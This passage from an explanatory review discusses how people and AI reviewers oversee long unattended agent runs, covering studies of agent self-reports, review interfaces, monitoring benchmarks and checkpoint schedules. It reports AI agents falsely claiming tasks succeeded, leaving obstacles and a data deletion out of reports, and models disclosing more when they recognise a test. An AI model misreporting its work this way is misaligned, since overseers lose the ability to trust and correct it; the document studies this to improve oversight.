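In the study, divergence from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code. The odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference in the odds, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.35. This result doesn't support using divergence to decide which runs to review most closely.

Agents often have good reason to depart from a plan, since they write it before they know what is in the files. Developers' later changes to the code are also a poor measure of error, because developers rewrite working code for many reasons and don't correct mistakes they never notice. If an agent departs from its plan in a harmful way and then reports that everything went as intended, developers may make fewer corrections because they are less likely to notice the mistake.

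The omission rate in agents' self-reports was about 1.6 percentage points higher for sessions whose code the developers later changed, a difference much too small for a reviewer to spot.

### The false reports that developers noticed

Tang and colleagues also looked for inaccurate self-reports, using 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two people checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

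The agent reported its work inaccurately in 23% of the 16,118 episodes, for example by claiming that an upload or a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27%) were more common. These categories overlap, and in more than a quarter of the inaccurate reporting cases the agent had also violated a constraint, for instance when it reported meeting a condition that it hadn't met.

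The 23% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often self-reports are false. It also leaves out the errors that matter most after a long absence, because a developer who accepts a false "All tests pass" and moves on doesn't complain. People caught many of the recorded cases by trying the result right away.

False reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Episodes of every kind became rarer per developer message over the same period, so agents weren't necessarily making more false reports. The rise also wasn't statistically significant in either code editor or command-line sessions when Tang and colleagues analysed them separately. Part of it may come from the growing proportion of command-line sessions, where false reports make up 27% of the complaints, compared with 20% in editors.

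Developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work on the command line than in editors, so command-line sessions are better evidence about long runs. In those sessions, developers objected less than half as often per message as they did in editors. The agents may have made fewer mistakes per instruction, or the developers may have been watching less closely, and conversation logs aren't enough to tell which.

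### Obstacles left out of the report

In the ten-action example, the script stopped at an empty column. The agent deleted records to get past the problem, then reported the result without mentioning the problem or the deletion. Evidence on this kind of omission is more useful to a reviewer than a count of all missing actions, because agents often change their method when they meet an obstacle.

OpenAI tests whether its models disclose obstacles when they report their work, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on what it calls "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card's overview, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The difference appeared in two tests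 of whether the models disclosed something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. More capable models therefore don't necessarily report on their own work more candidly.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Users can write similar instructions themselves. The hospital analyst could ask the agent to end with a list of everything that stopped it, every change of method and any data it left out. The analyst would only have to write one extra sentence at six in the evening, and unlike with a request to count the records, wouldn't have to foresee the problem. But like the notes behind Atlas's tree, the list would probably omit a deletion that the agent treated as routine cleaning.

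Self-reports may also be less candid in ordinary use than in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model discloses more when it recognises a test, an analyst's agent will leave out more than OpenAI measured. A change log made by ordinary software avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's account of its own work.

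## Which ways of showing a finished run help reviewers find errors?

The test of Atlas's tree collected ratings but didn't count how many errors people caught. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that measured accuracy, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and edits files.

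### Ten wrong totals out of twelve

The first study used Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, which shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave each one and come back. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a spreadsheet, and work out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

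Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipe task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the participants in those runs noticed, but none of them got the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

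The wrong pizza order came from a false line in the trace. The participant had added two side dishes and believed the trace when it showed three items in the basket, but the basket held only two.

These figures describe the person and the agent together. Some people saw the problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it, so ten out of twelve isn't a rate of missed errors. Still, most participants found the trace long or repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back if they didn't check it immediately. Eight of the twelve wanted to do other things while the agent ran.

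### Flowchart, citations or checklist

In the second study, the researchers summarised finished runs in three ways. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, for example that nobody buying a museum membership wanted to bring guests. Participants imagined they had set each task themselves and were returning to it. They could always open the original trace.

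| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants could also answer that they had too little information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

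The specification did best, but each design was tested on different tasks, which may have varied in difficulty. People also spent a third longer on the specification and checked the original trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. They may have found some of the errors through this extra reading.

### Why a sensible process proves little

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a flowchart only shows which steps an agent took, so reviewers can't tell from it how well the agent carried them out. For the aquarium question, the right method is to look up the prices, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent could follow this method but guess the youth price instead of taking it from the website.

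What a reviewer can learn from a sensible process depends on how much more common it is in right runs than in wrong ones. Suppose that 95% of right runs look sensible, and so do 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{sensible})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sensible})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90}$$

A reviewer who started at even odds should now be 51% sure that the answer is right. If an agent plans well even when it goes wrong, the last fraction is closer to 1, so the reviewer learns even less from the agent's process.

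Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. One participant approved a wrong answer because the display had evidence for every criterion they could think of. That evidence all came from the path the agent had taken, so it couldn't include a better source that the agent never opened. The assumptions helped two participants find errors by drawing attention to other possible choices. Another participant liked the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find.

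However, the researchers wrote all these summaries by hand, and the summaries repeated false statements in the trace. If the trace wrongly described a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick for it. Like Atlas's tree, the specification could also leave out a deletion that its writer saw as routine cleaning.

### Faster and surer, with no more errors caught

The third study combined the most useful parts in a new design, which put the specification below the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The design marked each requirement with a tick if it was met, a question mark if its status was unknown and a cross if it was contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer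 and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined design | Effect size $g$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, with a small correction for sample size. People who caught an error were on average 41 seconds faster with the new design. Dividing this by the spread of about 62 seconds gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65.

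The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the new design. The four-point gain in accuracy comes entirely from right answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the ordinary trace and none with the new design.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the highly visible green ticks contributed to the worrying rise in confidence. One participant accepted the results after finding that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

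The samples are so small that almost every effect is uncertain. The study had only 24 judgments of wrong answers per condition, a fifteenth of the roughly 360 needed to tell a 70% hit rate from a 60% one. A hit rate of 13 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%, and the interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. It is based on only 11 missed errors per condition and was calculated as if several answers from one person were independent.

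Small studies are better for finding out how reviewers go wrong than for ranking designs. A few participants are enough to show that reviewers sometimes approve a bad result because its process looks familiar, but six extra correct judgments are too few to justify choosing a specification over a flowchart. The studies also don't isolate the effect of waiting, since participants in the last two reviewed work they had neither assigned nor observed, with no review delay.

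### Looking up facts in a trace

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) found clearer gains in *AgentGUI*, but on an easier job. Their interface shows agents as workers in a pixel-art office, and clicking a desk opens that agent's activity feed, timeline, files and commands. Eight people each reviewed one finished run in AgentGUI and another in the agent software's standard dashboard, answering 14 or 15 questions about each. In one run the agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions.

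The questions covered the agent's overall activity, how it spent its time, the files it produced, the commands it ran, and the debugging of the run. Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard, and they reported less mental effort with AgentGUI. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard. Without one person who scored 50% on the dashboard, its average is about 84%, so the typical gain in accuracy was probably smaller than 13 points.

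Direct access to an event saves time, as the change log did for people monitoring aircraft. But the participants answered questions that someone else had chosen, with guidance on where to look. The hospital analyst could quickly look up how many records the script had kept, but nothing in the finished forecast would lead the analyst to check.

### Reviewers that can start at once

An AI reviewer can start as soon as the agent stops. If the hospital run ended at ten past six, a second model could read the log then and message the analyst while the request was still fresh. AgentGUI includes a basic reviewer of this kind. A "manager" model turns the task into a list of criteria, checks the log and files against them, and sends the agent back to finish what is missing. In tests with small agents, one such audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one model and from 92% to 98% for a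 larger one. But the scoring program checked only whether the required files existed, not whether their contents were correct.

Finding a questionable decision is harder. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built AgentMonBench to test whether models can find such decisions. Their paper, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, gives dropping incomplete records as an example of a decision the user should check. The benchmark has three subsets of 100 software examples each.

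SpecGAP deletes about five requirements from each task's description but leaves the code alone. The AI reviewer has to find what the code does that the description no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. SilentSwap keeps the description and makes five changes to the code that its existing tests don't catch. One such change might count an answer as right if it merely resembles the correct one. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a developer objected to something the agent did. It cuts off each session just before the complaint, and the AI reviewer has to identify the decision the developer was about to object to.

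### Putting the evidence in order

The relevant evidence may lie thousands of lines apart, so Sun and colleagues organise it before the reviewing model sees it. An ordinary program, with no language model, builds what they call an evidence-grounded behavior graph. For a trajectory, it goes through these steps:

1. It splits the record into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph the agent wrote is one piece, and so is each action together with its result. Every piece keeps its place in the original.
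2. It groups the pieces into "behaviors", each of which brings together what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported.
3. It collects behaviors that belong to the same task and links tasks that refer to or follow one another.
4. It presents the behaviors task by task, in their original order, and marks the task in progress at the cutoff as current.

For the hospital run, the graph could place the analyst's request, the command that deleted 2,000 records and the phrase "cleaned the data" side by side. The reviewing model would still have to detect that the three are inconsistent. For code, the program instead groups conditions, operations and results, and links functions that call each other or share data. The reviewing model then chooses files to read and receives the parts that match the task description and the functions directly linked to them.

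The table gives scores without and with the graph for six of the eight models tested, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | SpecGAP: finding the missing requirements | SilentSwap: locating the changed code | FeedbackTrace: identifying the disputed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
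| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |

Across all eight models and nine measures, the graph raised 67 of 72 scores, left one unchanged and lowered four. The losses were small, at most 0.025, and affected GPT-5.6 Terra on FeedbackTrace and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on SpecGAP. The gains were largest for locating changed code and much less reliable for understanding what a decision meant. All eight models ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set low, so they could probably do better with more reasoning.

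Longer records were harder to review even for models, whose memory doesn't fade overnight. Without the graph, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions, but in only 42% of the longest third. The longer sessions may also have contained subtler decisions, but the result fits the idea that a large amount of unobserved work makes review worse even without a delay. The graph raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

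### Too many alarms

In the main test, every example contained something worth reporting. Sun and colleagues also gave three models 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't. The last column is the sensitivity score, $d'$, calculated from their hit and false alarm rates:

| Model and input | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw record | 90% | 88% | 0.11 |
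| GPT-5.6 Luna, graph | 94% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Kimi K3, raw record | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3, graph | 58% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3, raw record | 46% | 36% | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3, graph | 54% | 16% | 1.09 |

GPT-5.6 Luna has by far the most hits, but only because it flags nearly everything. GLM-5.3 with the graph is the best of the six at telling the sessions apart. Even so, if 10 runs in 100 contained a decision worth checking, at these rates it would flag about 5 of them and miss the other 5, and it would also flag about 14 of the remaining 90. The user would have to look into about 19 warnings to find 5 real problems.

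Better displays may not fix this. In every FeedbackTrace failure the researchers examined, the model received material that included the relevant events but misjudged it. The people who approved wrong answers with the evidence on screen made the same kind of mistake.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review procedure for OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a classifier seemed to improve from 86 to 90 correct answers out of 120 when the agent added 80 training examples. Without the procedure, Codex reported the gain. With it, Codex traced 8 of the added examples to altered copies of the test data, told the user, and kept the original classifier. This shows what such a reviewer can catch, but each task had only one run with the procedure and one without.

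### Does the trajectory help an AI reviewer?

A code reviewer can look at only the finished changes (the diff) or also at the steps the agent took to make them (the trajectory). In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewing model finds more defects when it also sees the trajectory. Three coding agents each did the same 113 programming tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all 339 results using two review tools.

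A model produced the answer key by comparing each result with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw. The model wrote 882 comments on faults in the agents' code. In a test on 100 changes that people had reviewed, this method recovered 81% of the human comments on average.

| What the reviewing model had besides the code | Share of known faults found |
|---|---|
| The diff only | 23.0% |
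| The full trajectory | 25.9% |
| The user's and agent's messages, without actions and results | 29.0% |
| The full trajectory, from which it first picked useful evidence | 27.8% |
| The full trajectory, but only after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| A map of questions drawn from the trajectory | 30.4% |

Showing reviewers the full trajectory raised scores by less than three points on average, and slightly lowered them for code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers opened only about 10% of its text. They did best when they first turned the trajectory into a short list of questions, each tied to an event in the run, a place in the code and a test to try.

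In one task, a coding agent had to extend a library that converts data from one form to another. During the run, it wrote that its new method would still apply conversion rules added by users. The reviewing model tested this by adding a rule that always returned 999. The new method returned 1, so it was ignoring the rule. The reviewing model checked the agent's account, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin's participants often took a plausible account of the work as a reason to trust the result.

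The comparison unfairly favours the trajectory because reviewers who had only the diff did not receive the user's request, while every version of the trajectory gave access to it. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the code was for. Testing reviewers with the diff and the request, but nothing else from the trajectory, would show how much.

Reviews with the question map produced about as many comments as reviews with the diff alone (1,994 and 1,945 in total), so more commenting doesn't explain why they found more faults. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong. The map helped most with faults that made the code fail its task. Reviews with the map found 40% of these, compared with 23% for the diff alone, although the answer key contained only 51 such faults. A review typically took three to seven minutes with the map and about two with the diff,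 and both times are negligible compared with an overnight wait.

### What is left for the person

Even the best of these AI reviewers missed about 70% of the faults in the answer key, so an AI review that finds no faults is weak evidence that a run is sound. Someone also has to sort the useful comments from the rest. Luo and colleagues cite a study of 31,073 responses to CodeRabbit's AI reviews, in which developers rejected 56% of the comments. Some of the rejected comments were false, and others were redundant or missed what the developer intended.

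Even if AI reviewers made no mistakes, a person would still have work to do, because some questions can't be answered from the record. In the aquarium task, day-ticket prices varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the agent to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. In the recipe task, one participant knew that the agent had found only five of six dishes but was happy with that. A reviewing model can't identify an error in either case without information about what the person wants.

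One of the Codex tasks shows how an AI reviewer can pass such a choice to the user. The user asked for the best setting for a classifier without saying whether overall accuracy or catching every positive case mattered more. Codex on its own chose accuracy and explained this afterwards, but with the review procedure it asked the user first. An AI reviewer could likewise ask the hospital analyst whether to leave out patients with incomplete records, and the analyst could answer in seconds.

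### Handover between hospital shifts

Hospitals face a similar problem at shift changes, when a doctor takes over patients whose treatment they didn't watch and depends on what the previous doctor passes on. Starmer and colleagues tested a standard format for this handover, called I-PASS, in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, where the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

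Nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada introduced it, along with workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior doctors. Nurses searched the records for possible errors for six months before the change and six months after. Two doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

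The study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes during those years could have contributed to the drop in errors. Harm that better handovers couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, so a general improvement in care or a change in record-keeping is less likely to explain the whole drop. But errors fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, and the training may have mattered as much as the format.

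Later results are mostly encouraging. Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals with less financial and administrative support. Harvard Medical School reports that adverse events there fell by 47%, though the junior doctors themselves reported these events. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that written handovers were still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions. Most of the evidence concerns doctors in training, so *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* leaves open whether the programme has lasting value for experienced doctors.

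I-PASS specifies what a handover must contain, whereas an agent's self-report has no fixed contents and usually omits most of the run. The last element of I-PASS, the receiver's summary, would be the most unusual addition to agent software. Before approving the forecast, the analyst would have to write down what they think it covers. If they wrote "all 10,000 patients", a program that had counted the rows could show that the forecast covers 8,000. Doctors can also question a colleague who knows the patient and shares their training, so the benefit may not carry over to agents, but this step would be easy to test.

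## How many checkpoints should a long run have, and where?

A better display or an AI reviewer may help the hospital analyst find the deletion in the morning, but by then up to 388 later steps depend on it. The analyst could also have checked the work during the run. Each check would have taken time but limited how much work the agent could build on an error. Engineers worked out formulas for this trade-off decades before AI agents existed, and researchers have recently tested one schedule of checkpoints on people.

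### Time spent checking and work lost

Suppose each check takes $C$ minutes, the agent makes $\lambda$ serious errors per minute, and the person checks every $T$ minutes. Checking then takes up $C/T$ minutes for every minute of the run. An error occurs on average halfway between two checks, so the agent works on for another $T/2$ minutes before anyone finds it, and that work is lost. The total cost per minute is

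$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The total is smallest when both parts are equal, which happens at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}}$$

If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent makes one error in 240 minutes of work, the best interval is 49 minutes. An eight-hour run with two errors would cost:

| Minutes between checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes of work lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
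| 25 | 96 | 25 | 121 |
| 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| 98 | 24 | 98 | 122 |
| 240 | 10 | 240 | 250 |

Checking twice or half as often as is ideal adds only about 25% to the total, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

The time needed to get back into the task matters more. If rebuilding context adds 15 minutes to every check, each check takes 20 minutes and the best interval doubles to 98 minutes. The eight-hour run would then have about five checks instead of ten, counting the final review. A person who takes longer to get back into the task should check less often, but will then find more unobserved work each time.

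The formula also gives equal weight to a minute of the agent's time and a minute of the person's. If the agent's time gets only a tenth of the weight, the interval for 5-minute checks grows from 49 minutes to 155. That lower weight could be reasonable overnight, when nobody is waiting for the result, but not if the staffing office needs the forecast by nine.

### Saving a job on a 1974 mainframe

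The square-root rule comes from computing, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a job from which the machine can restart after a failure. Young derived the rule in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) for programs on large shared computers. One IBM machine Young knew of failed about every 14.7 hours of running time and took 15 seconds to save a job. For that machine, the formula gives one checkpoint every 21 minutes.

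Young's checkpoints save the machine's work without anyone inspecting it. Young assumed that a failure would be noticed almost immediately, so the machine loses the work it did between the last save and the failure. An agent that makes an unnoticed mistake keeps working, and loses the work it does between the mistake and the next checkpoint. Both losses average half the interval between checkpoints, so the same formula fits.

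It stops fitting if the reviewer can't tell where the error entered and has to throw away the whole interval. The same problem occurs in supercomputers, where a "silent error" corrupts data without stopping the program. Cavelan, Raina and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions*, give a more general rule, which in the notation used here is

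$$T = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\lambda f}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of an interval that has to be redone after an error, on average. With $f$ at one half, this is Young's formula. With $f$ at 1, the 49 minutes in the example shrink to 35. A clear record of the run therefore has a benefit beyond faster reviews. If it lets the analyst find the faulty step and keep the work before it, the analyst can come back less often.

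Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the whole-interval version on GPT-6 Astra. The model did 16 linked calculations with very large numbers, each starting from the previous result, and got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program that could compute the right answer checked the work at regular intervals, and the model redid any stretch that failed. The researchers correctly predicted which interval would keep the total work lowest, counting both steps and checks. When a check counted as much work as one step, it was best to check every 4 steps. When it counted as four steps, it was best to check every 8, and when it counted as sixteen, only at the end. The rule therefore works when the checker is always correct and always available, which no human reviewer can be.

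### Only the fixed part of a review matters

Longer stretches take longer to review, so $C$ isn't really constant. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time a check takes is exactly proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best policy is to check after every step. Reading 400 steps then takes the same total time in one sitting as in forty, so waiting saves no time.

Only the fixed time each review takes, however little there is to read, is a reason to review less often. In the earlier illustration of fan-out, a review took four minutes plus a fifth of the agent's running time. Only the four minutes belong in $C$, which gives an interval of 44 minutes, or 66 if the person also needs five minutes to reorient at each review. If long stretches are disproportionately hard to understand because later decisions depend on earlier ones, the best interval is shorter.

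### Supervisors who look too often

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied a similar problem in 1970 for people who supervise an industrial process. In his model, a supervisor periodically reads the state of the process, resets the controls using the best information available, and decides how long to wait before the next reading. Sheridan used preposterior analysis, which estimates before each reading how much it would improve the supervisor's actions and weighs that improvement against the effort of taking the reading.

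In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) compared people's behaviour with the best strategy for predicting a randomly varying signal. Participants chose how far ahead to predict before taking another reading, and their score combined a penalty for readings with the squared error of their predictions. They tended to avoid long intervals between readings, even when long ones were best.

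The signal in that task wandered around an average value. Once a reading is too old to be useful, waiting longer does little further harm, because the average remains a fair guess. If an agent deletes a fifth of the data, however, the error does not tend to correct itself, and the agent may build more work on it the longer it continues. People's reluctance to wait may therefore help them more with agents than it did in the laboratory, at least as long as checking back takes little effort.

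### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The square-root rule spaces checks evenly, but steps differ in difficulty and in how long they take to redo. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model that can place each checkpoint separately. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on five tasks, including booking a hotel, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. For most tasks, people saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this.

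They usually followed the same cycle. They compared the final state with what they wanted (confirm). If it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake (diagnose), told the agent how to fix it (correct), and waited while the agent repeated the work from there (redo).

Suppose a user has confirmed that everything up to step $i$ is right, and the next checkpoint comes after step $j$. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

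$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\,(D_{im} + W_m + R_{mj} + V_{m-1})$$

Here $c_j$ is the time to confirm the state after step $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the chance that steps $i+1$ to $j$ are all correct. $Q_m$ is the chance that the first mistake is at step $m$. If it is, the user spends time $D_{im}$ inspecting steps $i+1$ to $m$ and $W_m$ writing a correction, and the agent spends $R_{mj}$ redoing steps $m$ to $j$. $V_i$ is the smallest expected time from step $i$ onwards, the lowest $T[i,j]$ over all possible next checkpoints.

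The user spends time on confirmation at every checkpoint. If there are no mistakes, they continue from $j$. If the first mistake is at $m$, they inspect the steps up to $m$, the agent redoes everything from $m$ to $j$, and checking resumes from the last correct step, $m-1$. The time spent writing corrections doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when they find it.

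The solver works backwards from the final check, which always comes after the last step and leaves nothing to be done once it succeeds. It first finds the best next checkpoint for someone who has confirmed everything except the last step, then everything except the last two, and so on back to the start. Each result uses the ones already found, so the solver never has to try every combination of checkpoints.

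### A task with two steps

For a two-step task, we can calculate by hand whether it is worth checking after step 1 as well as at the end. This invented example ignores corrections and assumes that confirming a state, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one minute, and that every attempt at a step succeeds with probability $p$.

Start with someone who knows that step 1 is right. They confirm step 2, and if it is wrong, they diagnose it, wait for the agent to redo it and check again:

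$$V_1 = 1 + (1-p)(1 + 1 + V_1), \quad\text{so}\quad V_1 = \frac{3-2p}{p}$$

From the start of the task, the same method gives an expected time of $(6-4p)/p$ with the middle check and $(7-5p-p^2)/p$ without it. The middle check saves time when

$$p < (1-p) + p(1-p)$$

The left side is the time wasted confirming step 1 when it was right. On the right, $(1-p)$ is the minute saved when step 1 is wrong, because the agent doesn't have to redo step 2. The last term is the minute saved when only step 2 is wrong, because the user doesn't have to inspect step 1 again. The two sides are equal at $p = 0.618$, so a middle check saves time only if the agent gets a step wrong more than 38% of the time.

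A difficult return to the task can change that threshold in either direction:

| Change to the costs | A middle check pays if $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.618 |
| Every confirmation takes twice as long | 0.414 |
| Diagnosis takes twice as long per step after the two-step interval | 0.816 |
| Both | 0.667 |

Checkpoints should be less frequent if the user needs extra time at each one to rebuild context, but more frequent if mistakes are also much harder to trace through a long stretch of unobserved work. In this example, the two effects nearly cancel out. Which effect is larger in real reviews depends on how the time needed to diagnose a mistake grows with the amount of unobserved work, and hardly anyone has measured that.

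In a longer task, an early mistake spoils more work, so extra checks are worthwhile even at higher success rates per step. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' solver put a checkpoint at nearly every step when the success rate per step was 0.70 or lower. The number of checkpoints dropped quickly above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the final check remained.

### Forty-eight people and a simulated agent

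Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent with fixed timing and planted mistakes, so everyone saw equally good work. The tasks were filling a shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12 and playing Overcooked in 16. The researchers assumed the agent would get each step right 87.5%, 91% and 93% of the time, respectively, so only about a third of runs would have no mistakes.

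| | Check at the end only | Scheduled checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 s | 228.9 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 of 48 | 39 of 48 |

Checkpoints reduced the time by 13.5% overall, with reductions of 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. The effect depended heavily on where the mistake occurred. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when it came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because people had to consider only the latest steps. One participant who disliked checking only at the end said, "I don't know which step to check."

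Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved was waiting time. Diagnosis took about 22 seconds per task, and checkpoints cut that by 17%, or about four seconds, while total confirmation time rose. The rest of the saving must therefore have come from the agent redoing fewer steps while the participant waited. Someone who has gone home during a long run isn't waiting, so the same schedule could save much less of their day.

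The comparison also includes only runs with a mistake. In a run without one, extra checkpoints can only add time. If a third of all runs had no mistake, and checkpoints made those 4.5% slower, the average saving would drop to about 7.5%. On the other hand, when every step is equally risky, the first mistake comes early more often than late, and checkpoints help most with early mistakes.

Participants stayed at the screen for about four minutes per task, so they had little context to reconstruct. The researchers set the schedule using confirmation times that don't include the time needed to leave other work and return to the task. Even one extra minute per task for returning would have outweighed the 36-second gain. The experiment is good evidence for checkpoints when the user is already there, but it gives little guidance on how often to call back someone who is in a meeting.

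Time was also the only loss the model included. A wrong hotel date costs money and a wrong staffing forecast can harm patients, so a hospital might accept a slower schedule that catches more errors. The formula also needs a redo time, which doesn't exist for an action that nobody can undo.

### If a check can miss the error

In the model, a user who looks at a wrong result always sees that it is wrong, but even the eight people in the first study failed to identify a mistake in 5 of their 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, people noticed that their Overcooked game had gone wrong but couldn't find the original mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

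In the model, approving a state marks every earlier step as correct, and later searches skip those steps. This makes a missed error worse. If the analyst had approved the run at step 100 without noticing the deletion at step 12, a later search would start at step 101 and would not find the deletion.

Whether unreliable reviewers should check more or less often depends on why they miss errors. Suppose each check catches half of the errors present, close to the 13 of 24 that Grunde-McLaughlin's participants caught. If an error missed at one check still has a 50% chance of being caught at the next, errors survive for an average of one and a half intervals, compared with half an interval when every check is perfect. The example's best interval then falls from 49 minutes to 28. An error near the start of a run with four checks would escape all of them only about 6% of the time.

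But the reviewer may always recognise half of all errors and never recognise the other half. Extra checks then do nothing for the unrecognised half. The analyst who accepts "cleaned the data" at step 100, for example, will probably accept it again at step 200. The best interval between checks rises to 69 minutes because there are fewer errors that a check can catch.

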